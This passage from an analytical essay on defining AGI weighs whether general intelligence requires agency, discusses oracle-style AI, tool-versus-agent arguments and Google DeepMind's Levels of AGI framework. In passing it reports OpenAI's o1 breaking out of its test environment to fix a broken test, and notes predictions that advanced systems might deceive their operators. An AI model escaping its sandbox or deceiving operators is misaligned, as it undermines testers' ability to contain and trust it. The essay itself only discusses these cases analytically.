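Amodei's definition is the strictest because it lists the interfaces among the system's properties. A system disconnected from the internet would keep its knowledge and skill but no longer meet the definition. One could reasonably answer that "powerful" is meant to describe how the system can affect the world, in which case the connection matters.

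OpenAI's charter is hard to classify because "autonomous" can describe either an ability or a state of affairs. People call a car autonomous even when it is parked in a garage, but they don't call a province autonomous if the capital governs it directly, however well it could govern itself. Morris and colleagues object that defining AGI by economic value implies that somebody has to deploy the system, since an unused system produces none. The charter adds slightly to this problem by using "outperform" rather than "could outperform".

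### Is a job more than its tasks?

There is a case for keeping autonomy in the definition. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, complained that researchers kept making the goal easier. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he objected to definitions that let humans do the parts of a task that a human-level program would have to do itself.

A bookkeeper, for instance, does more than record payments. She notices that a supplier has billed twice, decides whether to call about it, remembers in March what the auditor wanted in November, and puts other work aside when the payroll fails. If a supervisor does all this and gives a machine one well-defined task at a time, the machine has done only part of the bookkeeper's job. On this argument, nobody can rate a system's competence at long-running work separately from its autonomy, because the supervisor supplies some of the competence.

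Simple arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the system gets each one right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Working alone, the system finishes the job correctly 37% of the time (0.99^100). With a supervisor who catches nine mistakes out of ten, the chance of an uncorrected mistake falls to 0.1% per step, and they finish the job correctly 90% of the time. The system would score 99% on a test of single steps in both cases.

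One objection to these definitions is that the employer chooses how much to supervise a system, so supervision doesn't show that the system lacks ability. A senior cashier doesn't become less competent when the bank starts requiring two signatures on every large payment. Likewise, a company might insist on approving everything a system does because of the law, its insurers or its own nervousness. This is why Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition.

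Both sides have a point, because a system can receive supervision without needing it. A system that needs a supervisor to catch its mistakes lacks part of the job's skill, while one whose supervisor approves every step and never changes anything has all of it. An employer could tell which kind of system they have by asking the supervisor to write down corrections without making them, then looking at the finished work. The argument from jobs therefore shows that a system must be able to work alone to count as doing a job. It doesn't show that the system must actually be working alone, though the charter's wording can suggest that it must.

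Running that trial in a real business for months requires letting the system act at least once. Suleyman thought there should be a conversation, and likely a pause, before anyone put a system like the one he described into operation. Simulated companies are safer but may leave out the surprises that make the work hard.

Supervision can also change how well a capable system performs. A system working at 10 times human speed finishes a 40-hour job in four hours, and one working at 100 times human speed finishes it in 24 minutes. If a person has to approve 50 steps and spends five minutes on each, the totals become about eight hours and about four and a half. The second system works ten times as fast as the first but now finishes less than twice as fast. Anyone comparing such systems with humans has to decide whether to include the time spent waiting for approval.

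A few jobs require authority as well as skill. A judge's rulings bind people because she has the authority to make them. Even if a program drafted better rulings for her to sign, no amount of skill would make it a judge. A definition that counted such jobs would therefore partly measure what the law allows.

Jobs are also an unstable measure because they change when machines arrive. In work for the OECD, Nóra Révai notes that technology usually transforms jobs and tasks rather than fully replacing them, and Ernest Davis writes that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of doing what people did. Nilsson's list, for example, includes "dishwasher". Machines have washed plates unsupervised for decades, but people still have to scrape the plates and load and unload the machines. A restaurant could also eliminate the job without any AI by switching to disposable plates.

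## Does general intelligence require agency?

Most jobs call for some independence, so a definition of AGI based on jobs will too. It doesn't follow that intelligence itself requires any. People who hold that a generally intelligent system must be an agent may mean any of three things:

- *A claim about meaning:* agency is part of what intelligence is, so a system without agency isn't intelligent, however good its answers are.
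- *A claim about learning:* a system can become generally capable only by acting and seeing what happens.
- *A claim about use:* a generally capable system might not have to be an agent, but people will turn it into one.

Agency might be part of what general intelligence is, it might be needed to acquire general intelligence, or it might just be what companies build into the systems they sell. Each of these could be true without the others. A surgeon who loses the use of her hands still knows how to operate, even if she could have learned only by operating. If every AI company sold only agents, that would be evidence of what customers want, but it wouldn't show that intelligence requires agency.

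### The Oracle of Delphi

In their *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They look for abilities in several domains (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth).

Chen and colleagues considered no single test decisive. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, lists three tiers of evidence in their argument. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the best language models had already reached the first two tiers, and that people credit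 one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

They grant that these models do not form independent goals or act unprompted. Even a coding agent typically waits for a user to give it a task. But "intelligence does not require autonomy", they write, in a passage that a reader quotes at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when somebody asks. (Bubeck and colleagues had used a similar oracle against Legg and Hutter.)

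One argument that intelligence does not require agency starts from the premise that a system that answered any question accurately would be intelligent. Its second premise is that such a system need not choose goals or act on its own initiative, which is hard to deny because the example is defined that way. The argument therefore depends on whether answering accurately is enough for intelligence.

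Will Conner, the reader who quoted the passage, thought that Chen and colleagues had hardly defended their claim that the oracle is generally intelligent. They say that people should not conflate intelligence with autonomy just because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, but neither point shows that the claim is true. Conner suggested instead that a generally intelligent system must be able to apply what it knows in one field to another, set itself new goals when something unfamiliar happens, and adjust how it pursues them.

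An oracle can work out a sensible new goal without adopting it. Suppose a warehouse is flooding and nobody has planned for it. If the manager asks what she should try to achieve first, a good oracle will tell her to cut the power and move the medicines upstairs. People don't usually consider an adviser less intelligent because she leaves the decisions to her client.

An oracle, which only answers questions, would not notice a flood by itself, but a timer could send it camera pictures every minute with the question "Does anything need doing?" If the oracle then spotted the water, the timer would have supplied the missing initiative without being intelligent. Agency also involves carrying out a plan over many steps and correcting it along the way. An oracle can help with this too if somebody reports back to it after each step, though at some point this arrangement makes it an agent that acts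 slowly through another person.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more damaging objection at Daily Nous. He argued that a large enough look-up table could handle any task done through a keyboard, yet no one would call it intelligent. Such a table would be an oracle, so if Maudlin is right, accurate answers are not enough for intelligence, and the premise fails as it stands. But this doesn't help the case for agency, because giving the table the power to act wouldn't make it intelligent. A still larger table could list an action for every possible situation, and an unsupervised robot could follow it for years without being any more intelligent than the first table.

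### The replies in print

Only one of the main published replies relies much on agency. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their response in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus list three standards they find in the original definitions of AGI: robustness across environments, reliable generalization to new situations, and "autonomous goal-directed behavior". They argue that language models fall short of the third because the models lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate tasks and to check and correct the results.

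This history is only partly right. Goertzel and Pennachin called for autonomous self-control in their 2007 preface. But in the definition by Legg and Hutter, whom the reply cites as a standard source, the goal comes from the environment. The reply also cites the ten-ability definition that Marcus co-wrote with Hendrycks and others, which gives no points for having persistent goals.

Most of the reply addresses a separate question, whether good results come from good judgment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Loru and colleagues in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but where the evidence was mixed, people frequently withheld a firm verdict while the models tended to give a confident one. This is a good reason to doubt that matching answers reflect matching abilities, but the ability in question is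 knowing what one doesn't know, which an oracle needs as much as an agent does. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that models are brittle in new situations, but that objection soon weakened as scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly over the following months.

Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects to defining intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks. He argues that this definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". He also finds it too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy it, just as pyrite would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellow metal. He takes the essence of intelligence to be forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, computers only simulate this, since they process symbols without grasping their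 meaning.

Feser's own definition doesn't mention action, so a thinker who never did anything could satisfy it. If computers can't grasp meanings, attaching one to a robot arm presumably won't change that. So he rejects the conclusion of Chen and colleagues, but his argument doesn't support the idea that their mistake was to leave out agency. His charge of circularity does matter here, though, because unless we specify which tasks are cognitive, we can't tell whether deciding what to do next is one of them.

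Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, argues that people have no explanation for human cognitive behavior other than intelligence, whereas a language model's known mechanism, statistical prediction of the next word or word fragment, explains its behavior without any. By the same reasoning, humans would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists completed their account of the brain, and nobody would conclude that. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism, roughly the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. But someone who demands agency can also be a functionalist who wants the system to do more.

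The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same, although "AGI" brings to mind the robots of science fiction. People could therefore reasonably reserve the name "AGI" for autonomous systems even if intelligence doesn't require autonomy, but they couldn't cite the nature of intelligence as their reason.

### Intelligence as adapting

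Other researchers' definitions of intelligence seem to include some kind of activity. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) defines it as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By "insufficient", Wang means that the system has limited speed and memory, that new tasks with some time pressure can arrive at any moment, and that the tasks can be about anything, so the system will meet problems it has no procedure for solving.

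For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however impressive, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. By his definition, a sorting program that always works has no intelligence, while a system that learns from experience and does its best with an unfamiliar problem has some, even if it does poorly. A system that adjusts sensibly to past experience is still adapting even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a commentary, calls Wang's definition "agent-centric" and suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or an expert intelligent.

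Wang's definition excludes the look-up table and any other oracle that never changes, but allows one that budgets its time and learns from each question to answer the next one better. He says the system must cope with whatever others tell or ask it to do, so it doesn't have to find its own tasks. It needs agency only in the thin sense that giving an answer counts as an action.

The language models of 2026 are hard to classify under his definition. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so its ability seems constant. Yet the same model can pick up a new notation during a conversation or keep notes on earlier mistakes. Whether this is adaptation within the system's lifetime depends on whether the notes are part of the system.

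Michael Timothy Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also defines intelligence as adaptation, but his standard for AGI is much more demanding. He counts a system as an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. An artificial scientist has to prioritize, plan and perform useful experiments, and he says this requires autonomy, agency, motives, the ability to learn cause and effect, and a balance between exploring and using what it already knows.

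Part of Bennett's reasoning is that nobody can rate software by itself. He writes success as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ the hardware that turns it into behavior, and *f*₃ the surroundings, including the people who judge the result. Changing *f*₂ or *f*₃ can turn success into failure even if *f*₁ stays the same. For example, a navigation program that steers a boat well might steer a truck badly. Bennett therefore measures the whole system and treats its purpose as what it does, not as a separate goal inside the software.

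This is a good argument for testing software together with its equipment, but it doesn't show that the equipment must include the means to act alone. An oracle also has hardware and surroundings. The demand for autonomy and motives comes from choosing a scientist, whose job includes doing experiments, as the standard. If Bennett had chosen a great reference librarian, who must also adapt to any question, the list of requirements would have been shorter.

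In the discussion of the *Nature* article at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one reader argued more directly that intelligence requires agency, because intelligent behavior requires intentional action. An experienced painter and a child slapping paint on a canvas might make the same movements, but only the painter's are intelligent, because they show skill. Skill, unlike a dumb habit, is a disposition to succeed intentionally, and acting intentionally means doing one thing in order to bring about another.

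If this is right, the claim about meaning is true, since intentional action is the standard philosophical mark of agency. But the oracle may also act intentionally. A person who searches her memory to answer a question is acting intentionally, even if she sits still, and the reader saw no barrier in principle to an AI system doing the same. Because the argument counts answering questions as a way of being an agent, it requires much less agency than its conclusion suggests.

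### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, considers the reverse question of whether agency requires intelligence. He thinks ChatGPT and similar systems are a new form of agency, although they do not think, reason or understand. Unlike a sea wave, which also affects the world, ChatGPT can learn to do so better, because its makers used reinforcement learning to improve its replies. People used to assume that anything that acted so successfully must be an animal, a person or a spirit, but Floridi writes, "We have liberated agency from intelligence." In a later Moritz College of Law talk, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he still described AI as a decoupling of agency from intelligence.

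If Floridi is right, agency isn't enough for intelligence, but this leaves open whether intelligence needs agency. His view and that of Chen and colleagues could both be true in general, since some systems might have only intelligence and others only agency.

Chen and colleagues and Floridi reach conflicting conclusions about language models, the main example for both. Part of their disagreement is verbal. Chen and colleagues say the models lack autonomy because they don't set goals or initiate actions, while Floridi has always used a weaker notion of agency that requires neither. The disagreement over intelligence is real. Floridi's evidence in 2023 included a mistake ChatGPT made when asked to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, and such mistakes have become much rarer. But he would presumably still deny that a model was intelligent if it never made them, since his main point is that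 language models process the form of a text and not its meaning.

Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, takes the opposite view on both counts and would call something an "agent" only if things can be "up to" it. By that standard, a system that improves because someone else trained it has not yet shown agency.

### Whether a system must act in order to learn

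The claim about learning is easier to test, and the argument for it is mostly about learning cause and effect. Someone who only watches the world can see which things occur together but may be unable to tell which one causes the other. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, half with a mild form of a disease and half with a severe form, and doctors give a drug mainly to the severe cases. Someone who only watches may be unable to tell whether the drug or the severity of the disease caused the patients' outcomes.

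| | Mild cases that recover | Severe cases that recover | All that recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 9 of 10 | 16 of 40 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Did not take it | 32 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 35 of 50 (70%) |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups, but an observer who doesn't know how ill each patient was will conclude that it does harm. If the doctors gave the drug to everyone, 65 patients would recover (45 mild and 20 severe), and if they gave it to no one, 55 would. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(recovery | drug) = 0.5 but P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.65, where "do" means that somebody imposes the treatment regardless of the patient's condition. According to the magazine Commonweal, Pearl thinks that systems which only find patterns in data are at the ground level of what may lead to true AI.

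The example shows that observation can mislead, but not that a learner must do the experiment herself. She could get the right answer from the table by comparing mild cases with mild and severe with severe, provided she knew that nothing else affected the doctors' choices. She could also read the report of a trial. Nearly everyone who knows that smoking causes cancer learned it from other people. A language model's training text contains many repair manuals, reports of experiments, and complaints about what happened after someone made a mistake. Someone had to intervene in the world to produce this knowledge, but not necessarily the model.

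It is less certain how much causal knowledge the models have drawn from text. Chen and colleagues hold that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed, and that language models have this ability. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (updated July 2026), Joyce Chai and Peter Railton agree that the models can support answers to "What if?" questions, but they call this ability relatively shallow so far and leave open how far it can go toward genuine counterfactual reasoning.

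Some of the best evidence from 2026 is GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the player has to discover what each key does. Astra's knowledge comes largely from text, yet it finished most levels in fewer actions than the human baseline. So learning from text doesn't prevent a system from becoming very good at discovering causes. But Astra isn't a purely passive learner, because it discovered these causes by pressing keys, and companies also train such models by trial, error and reward. AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics come closer to showing what a passive learner can do, but they don't test the claim about causes, because mathematical proofs don't involve causes.

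Chai and Railton's own argument goes beyond causation. "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry", they write, because anyone who acts on an expectation may find that it was wrong. They cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it learned better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton also argue that agency and intelligence had to evolve together. A sponge larva with only the precursor of a nervous system can swim toward light and find a place to settle, and creatures with even a limited ability to act could learn a little more.

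Evolution is one way of arriving at intelligence, and it had no written knowledge to learn from. AlphaZero shows that acting can be a very good way to learn, at least in a game where a computer can play millions of times and always knows who won. It also shows why the claim about learning doesn't support the claim about meaning. Once the program is trained, a chess player can use it as an adviser that only names the best move, and whatever understanding of chess it has stays the same.

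Agency can also make learning more efficient. If a machine has 1,023 settings and fails at every setting above an unknown limit, a learner who chooses her own tests can find the limit in 10 tests by starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. A learner who receives the results in random order needs about 680 of them on average, because she must see both the highest safe setting and the lowest failing one. On harder problems, this difference can determine whether a learner finds the answer at all.

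However, choosing the tests is what reduces the number needed, and the system doesn't have to carry them out itself. An oracle could tell a technician "Try 512 next" and need the same 10 tests. So learning efficiently may require a system to influence what happens next, but not to act unsupervised.

### Whether people will build agents anyway

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals and proposed "Comprehensive AI Services" instead. In this model, AI research produces a growing collection of services, such as translating, designing circuits or planning a delivery route, and eventually a service that develops new services. Together, these services can do anything an AGI could. In an earlier talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), he explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to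 the "general" in AGI. He avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent. Agents would still exist, but as products for particular purposes.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more restrictive proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without acting in it. Unlike Bennett's artificial scientist, which performs experiments, it would leave them to people. Bengio and colleagues want to use it, among other things, to help research how to build even smarter AI more safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

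Keeping such a system from becoming an agent requires care, because even its answers can change the world. Suppose a weak bank has a 40% chance of failing if a respected forecaster predicts it will survive, and a 90% chance if she predicts it will fail, since her prediction starts a run. Predicting survival is then right 60% of the time, and predicting failure is right 90% of the time. A system that learned from the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore come to predict failures and cause them. As remedies, Bengio and colleagues suggest fixing the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the real world, and restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody ever saw the forecast.

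Neither proposal includes a prediction that people will choose to do without agents, and the writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, thinks that they won't. He defines a tool AI as one that only computes and informs, leaving every action to a human. He expects tool AIs to lose to agents, partly because waiting for a human is slow and expensive, which makes them less useful. He also expects agents to be more intelligent, because they can direct their own learning, for example by deciding which examples to study or how long to think about a problem.

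The point about usefulness is hard to dispute for some products. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify each turn and which must sometimes brake before anyone could approve it. The point about intelligence is weaker, because a system can choose what to study without being free to act on anything else, as with the machine and its 1,023 settings. A company could let a model decide how long to think and still allow it only to answer questions. Gwern would probably call this the beginning of an agent, and he would be right in the thin sense of the term.

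*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI may recommend its own use as an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best realistic plan to reach a goal with the resources she has, including the AI. If the AI is very capable, the best plan may well be to put it in charge. The title is misleading, since the AI doesn't have to want anything to recommend this. The argument shows that using an AI as an agent is tempting, but the user still has to accept the plan, and she could have asked for the best plan that leaves the AI out.

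AI systems might also become agents without anyone deciding to make them so. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever the engineers intended. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a test that wasn't working. This is a warning about autonomy, because the model went beyond what its testers expected. It is less clearly a sign of volition, because by this account o1 acted to complete the task it had been given.

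Since 2025 the market has mostly moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents. That figure includes developers who were only exploring them, and IBM sells such software, but the direction is clear. AI developers who could have sold only systems that answer questions chose to sell coding agents as well, and users wanted them.

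This is strong evidence for the claim about use, and it also fits part of Drexler's picture. The same model can answer questions in a chat window and, with different software around it, repair code for hours, so its agency is something people can choose to add. Four years after his report, Drexler wrote in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence* that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from what he had expected. He had placed the generality in the collection of services, but much of it has appeared inside single models, which matters for definitions of AGI.

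The spread of agents is weaker evidence about whether an oracle could be equally intelligent, because companies had commercial reasons to build agents and nobody has spent comparable sums on a system like the Scientist AI. It also doesn't show that the Scientist AI is a bad idea, since its inventors were recommending that developers take this approach, not predicting that they would. It does show that anyone who follows their advice will have to give up products that customers want.

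### Which kind of agency the arguments support

People on both sides often write "agency" or "autonomy" where their arguments support something narrower.

| Argument | What it supports if it works | Does it reach volition? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: an oracle would be intelligent | Intelligence without autonomy or volition, though answering may itself be an action | No, it denies the need for it |
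| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: the original standards | Agency with lasting goals, and autonomy, as part of the term "AGI" | Possibly, since they also ask for "self-directed" competence |
| Conner: forming new goals in new situations | Agency | Only if the goals are more than steps toward an assigned one |
| Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and time | Agency in a thin sense | No, since others may set the tasks |
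| Bennett: AGI as an artificial scientist | Agency and autonomy | It asks for motives, but not for endorsing them |
| Skill as intentional success | Agency, which an oracle might have | No |
| Chai and Railton: learning by acting | Agency while learning | Not by itself |
| Gwern: agents beat tools | Agency and autonomy in use | No |

The closest thing to an argument for volition is a remark by Chai and Railton about flexibility. They observe that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI agents and the agents only choose the steps, while natural agents also form and change their final goals. They explain that the more an animal's responses are wired in, the less it can adapt its perceptions, goals and actions to new circumstances.

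This explains why wired-in behavior is a handicap, but a system with a fixed goal can still vary its responses. A rescue robot that finds a building empty and moves on to the next has changed its plan while still trying to rescue people. Abandoning that goal too might make it freer, but wouldn't make it better at rescuing people. Animals benefited from being able to change their goals because no one was there to give them better ones.

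To show that general intelligence requires volition, someone would have to find a cognitive task that a system can do only if the goal is its own. Even choosing a research problem worth five years of work does not seem to qualify, because doctoral supervisors regularly do this for their students.

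## Levels of AGI: performance and generality

If no cognitive task requires a goal of one's own, a definition of AGI can rate how well a system does tasks and treat its independence separately. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, takes this approach, rating performance and generality in one table and autonomy on a separate scale.

Morris and colleagues posted the paper in November 2023 and updated it two months later. In July 2024, they published it at a machine learning conference as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments. In a September 2025 revision, they renamed the second-highest level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept its threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) had already used the new name that April.

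### Six principles

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the nine earlier definitions they compared, and they think every definition of AGI should meet them.

1. *Capabilities, not processes.* A definition should concern what a system can do. Whether a machine thinks is harder to measure, and they consider it less important for judging the machine's effects. They allow that this may change if researchers learn to read the inner workings of AI models.
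2. *Generality and performance.* Some earlier definitions asked only for breadth. Morris and colleagues also ask for skill, because they don't think a system that attempts everything unreliably is an AGI in the usual sense.
3. *Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.* Physical skills are optional. A body might turn out to be necessary for learning certain mental tasks, but it would then be a route to AGI and not part of the definition. Learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, on the other hand, are prerequisites for generality.
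4. *Potential, not deployment.* Passing the tests is enough. If a system had to be in use to count, then laws, public opinion and safety worries could decide whether AGI existed.
5. *Ecological validity.* Tests should consist of tasks that people value in real life, including social and artistic ones, even if a computer can't score them easily.
6. *The path to AGI, not a single endpoint.* The model here is the set of levels for self-driving cars, which made it easier to discuss policy and progress. Each level of AGI should eventually have its own tests and its own list of risks.

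### Which kinds of agency the principles leave out

The principle of "capabilities, not processes" defines AGI by what a system can do, so it leaves out the internal states involved in agency. On the standard account in philosophy, an agent acts because of what it wants and believes, and Frankfurt's volition is an attitude toward one's own wants. Under this principle, a system that did every task well could be an AGI whether or not it wanted anything.

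Under the principle of "Potential, not deployment", a system's rating does not depend on how much autonomy people give it in use, so a system whose owner approves every step keeps its rating.

Neither principle removes the *ability* to pursue a goal. If the test includes organizing a conference for 200 people, a system has to book rooms, chase speakers and cope when one cancels. Morris and colleagues want open-ended and interactive tasks in the test, and their principle of ecological validity also favors such tasks, since a lot of valuable work takes days. But they haven't written the list of tasks. An oracle might pass a test made up of exam questions but fail one made up of jobs, so the amount of agency an AGI needs depends on which tasks are chosen.

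The safety plan by Shah and colleagues is for "Exceptional AGI", which they state includes conversational systems as well as agentic ones, so a system does not have to be agentic to qualify for the label.

The principles also conflict a little. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 "Expert" in theory but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because users had trouble prompting it. They concluded that a good test would measure deployed rather than idealized performance, which seems to contradict "potential, not deployment". The two are compatible if testers observe what ordinary users get out of the system in a laboratory, which shows realistic performance without a public release. But someone still has to decide whether to rate a system by what an expert user can get from it or by what everyone else can.

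### The table

The table's rows are levels of performance. Its columns are "narrow", for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive abilities such as learning new skills. The example systems and "not yet" verdicts date from 2023 and early 2024.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
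| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson, detectors of abusive comments, and language models on some tasks | Not yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | Not yet |
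| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence (ASI), not yet |

A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. For example, a Competent AGI could be Superhuman at chess.

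Level 0 is for systems that aren't AI, however well they perform. A calculator belongs there even though it is better at arithmetic than anyone alive. This sorts systems by how they work, which is odd in a framework that excludes processes from its criteria, but it matters only if someone wants to classify a calculator as AGI. The framework also has no level for an AI system that performs worse than an unskilled human.

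The top row, Superhuman, covers two kinds of achievement. AlphaFold qualifies because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the best scientists can. Morris and colleagues also count abilities that people don't have at all, such as talking to animals or reading thoughts from brain signals. Percentiles don't work well for these abilities, because a program that understood one whale call in fifty would outperform every human and so get the same rating as one that understood them all.

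*Levels of AGI* predicts different risks at different levels. Below Expert, most of the danger would come from people who misuse AI, on purpose or by accident. An Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could put many people out of work. The paper associates the most extreme risks with the top two levels, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. These predictions are not part of the definition, but they show the advantage of having levels. Shah and colleagues could say exactly which AGI their plan was for, and that they were leaving superintelligence for later.

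### The 2023 verdict on chatbots

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots as "Emerging AGI". The leading models were then Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, and the paper gave mathematics and factual accuracy as examples of weak areas. The rating is now out of date. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics.

This assessment is still repeated, but the evidence for it is out of date because developers have replaced the models it describes several times. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, applied it to the systems of around 2024. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones cited the framework to say that no public system had reached Competent AGI.

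A 2026 model would score much higher on many tasks. Whether this makes it a Competent AGI, or something higher, depends on how one converts its scores into a level.

### Rating an invented system

Suppose testers give a system ten tasks and compare it with skilled adults on each.

| Task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 99 |
| Writing a short program | 95 |
| Summarizing a report | 92 |
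| Solving algebra problems | 90 |
| Planning a trip | 70 |
| Drafting a contract | 60 |
| Explaining a joke | 55 |
| Reading a floor plan | 52 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 40 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 20 |

Eight of the ten scores reach the 50th percentile and four reach the 90th. If "most" means a majority, eight scores are enough to make the system a Competent AGI, but four are too few to make it an Expert AGI. If "most" means 90%, a Competent AGI needs nine scores at or above the 50th percentile, so the system is only Emerging, the level of the 2023 chatbots.

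The system's rating depends on its sixth-best score, 60, under a majority rule and on its ninth-best, 40, under a 90% rule.

Morris and colleagues deliberately don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass to reach a level. They write that a system that passes the majority of the tasks at a level can be assumed to have that level "for practical purposes". In a footnote, however, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%, since people are also bad at some things and we still call them generally intelligent.

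"Levels of AGI" also includes a rule for excluding systems. To show that a system is not an AGI at a given level, testers need only find several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do well enough. This can contradict the majority rule. A system that passes 80 tasks out of 100 has passed a majority, but it has also failed 20, which is surely "several". The rules agree only if the required share is close to 100%, so the footnote is probably the better guide to the intended standard.

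The list of tasks matters just as much. Suppose the testers decide that translating a letter is too broad a task and replace it with separate tasks for business letters, love letters, complaints and invitations. The system scores 99 on all four. It now reaches the 90th percentile on seven of the 13 tasks, or 54%, so it counts as an Expert AGI under the majority rule even though its abilities have not changed.

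Every list involves choices about how to divide tasks, even if nobody would split up letters like this on purpose. Programming could count as one task or thirty. A company that rates its own model will presumably be tempted to divide whatever the model does best into more tasks.

### Where the earlier definitions end up

Levels are useful partly because they can accommodate rival definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs, and Morris and colleagues place that claim at the Emerging level. They think the Competent level best matches many of the other definitions, including those of Legg, Suleyman and Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who defines AGI as a system that isn't specialized but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at the Exceptional level.

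The table is a useful rough guide. It shows, for example, that someone who says AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who says it is years away may be referring to different rows. But the table has only two dimensions, and most of these definitions have features it can't represent.

Morris and colleagues discuss the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter at some length. They like that it doesn't depend on how a system works and criticize its economic yardstick, but they don't comment on its opening words, "highly autonomous". They then classify the charter's AGI by performance alone, so an Exceptional AGI that only answered questions would belong in the same cell, even if it couldn't do a day's work by itself.

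The charter's level is also debatable because "outperform humans" is ambiguous. The charter belongs at Exceptional if the phrase means outperforming nearly all humans, but two rows lower, at Competent, if it means outperforming a typical worker.

Suleyman's test seems too hard for the table's Competent row. A Competent system has to match the median skilled adult, and very few experienced shopkeepers could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. Morris and colleagues may have been thinking of his broader idea of an AI that can carry out complicated real-world projects, which they prefer to the money-making test. Even then, the table records how well the system does the project, not how much of it the system does alone.

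Shanahan's definition has a different problem, because it is about what a system can *learn*, while the levels rate what it can already do. A system that could master any profession in a month but hasn't started yet would meet his definition but fail almost every task on a list of professional work. Including "learning new skills" among the tasks helps only a little, because under a majority rule it is one task among many.

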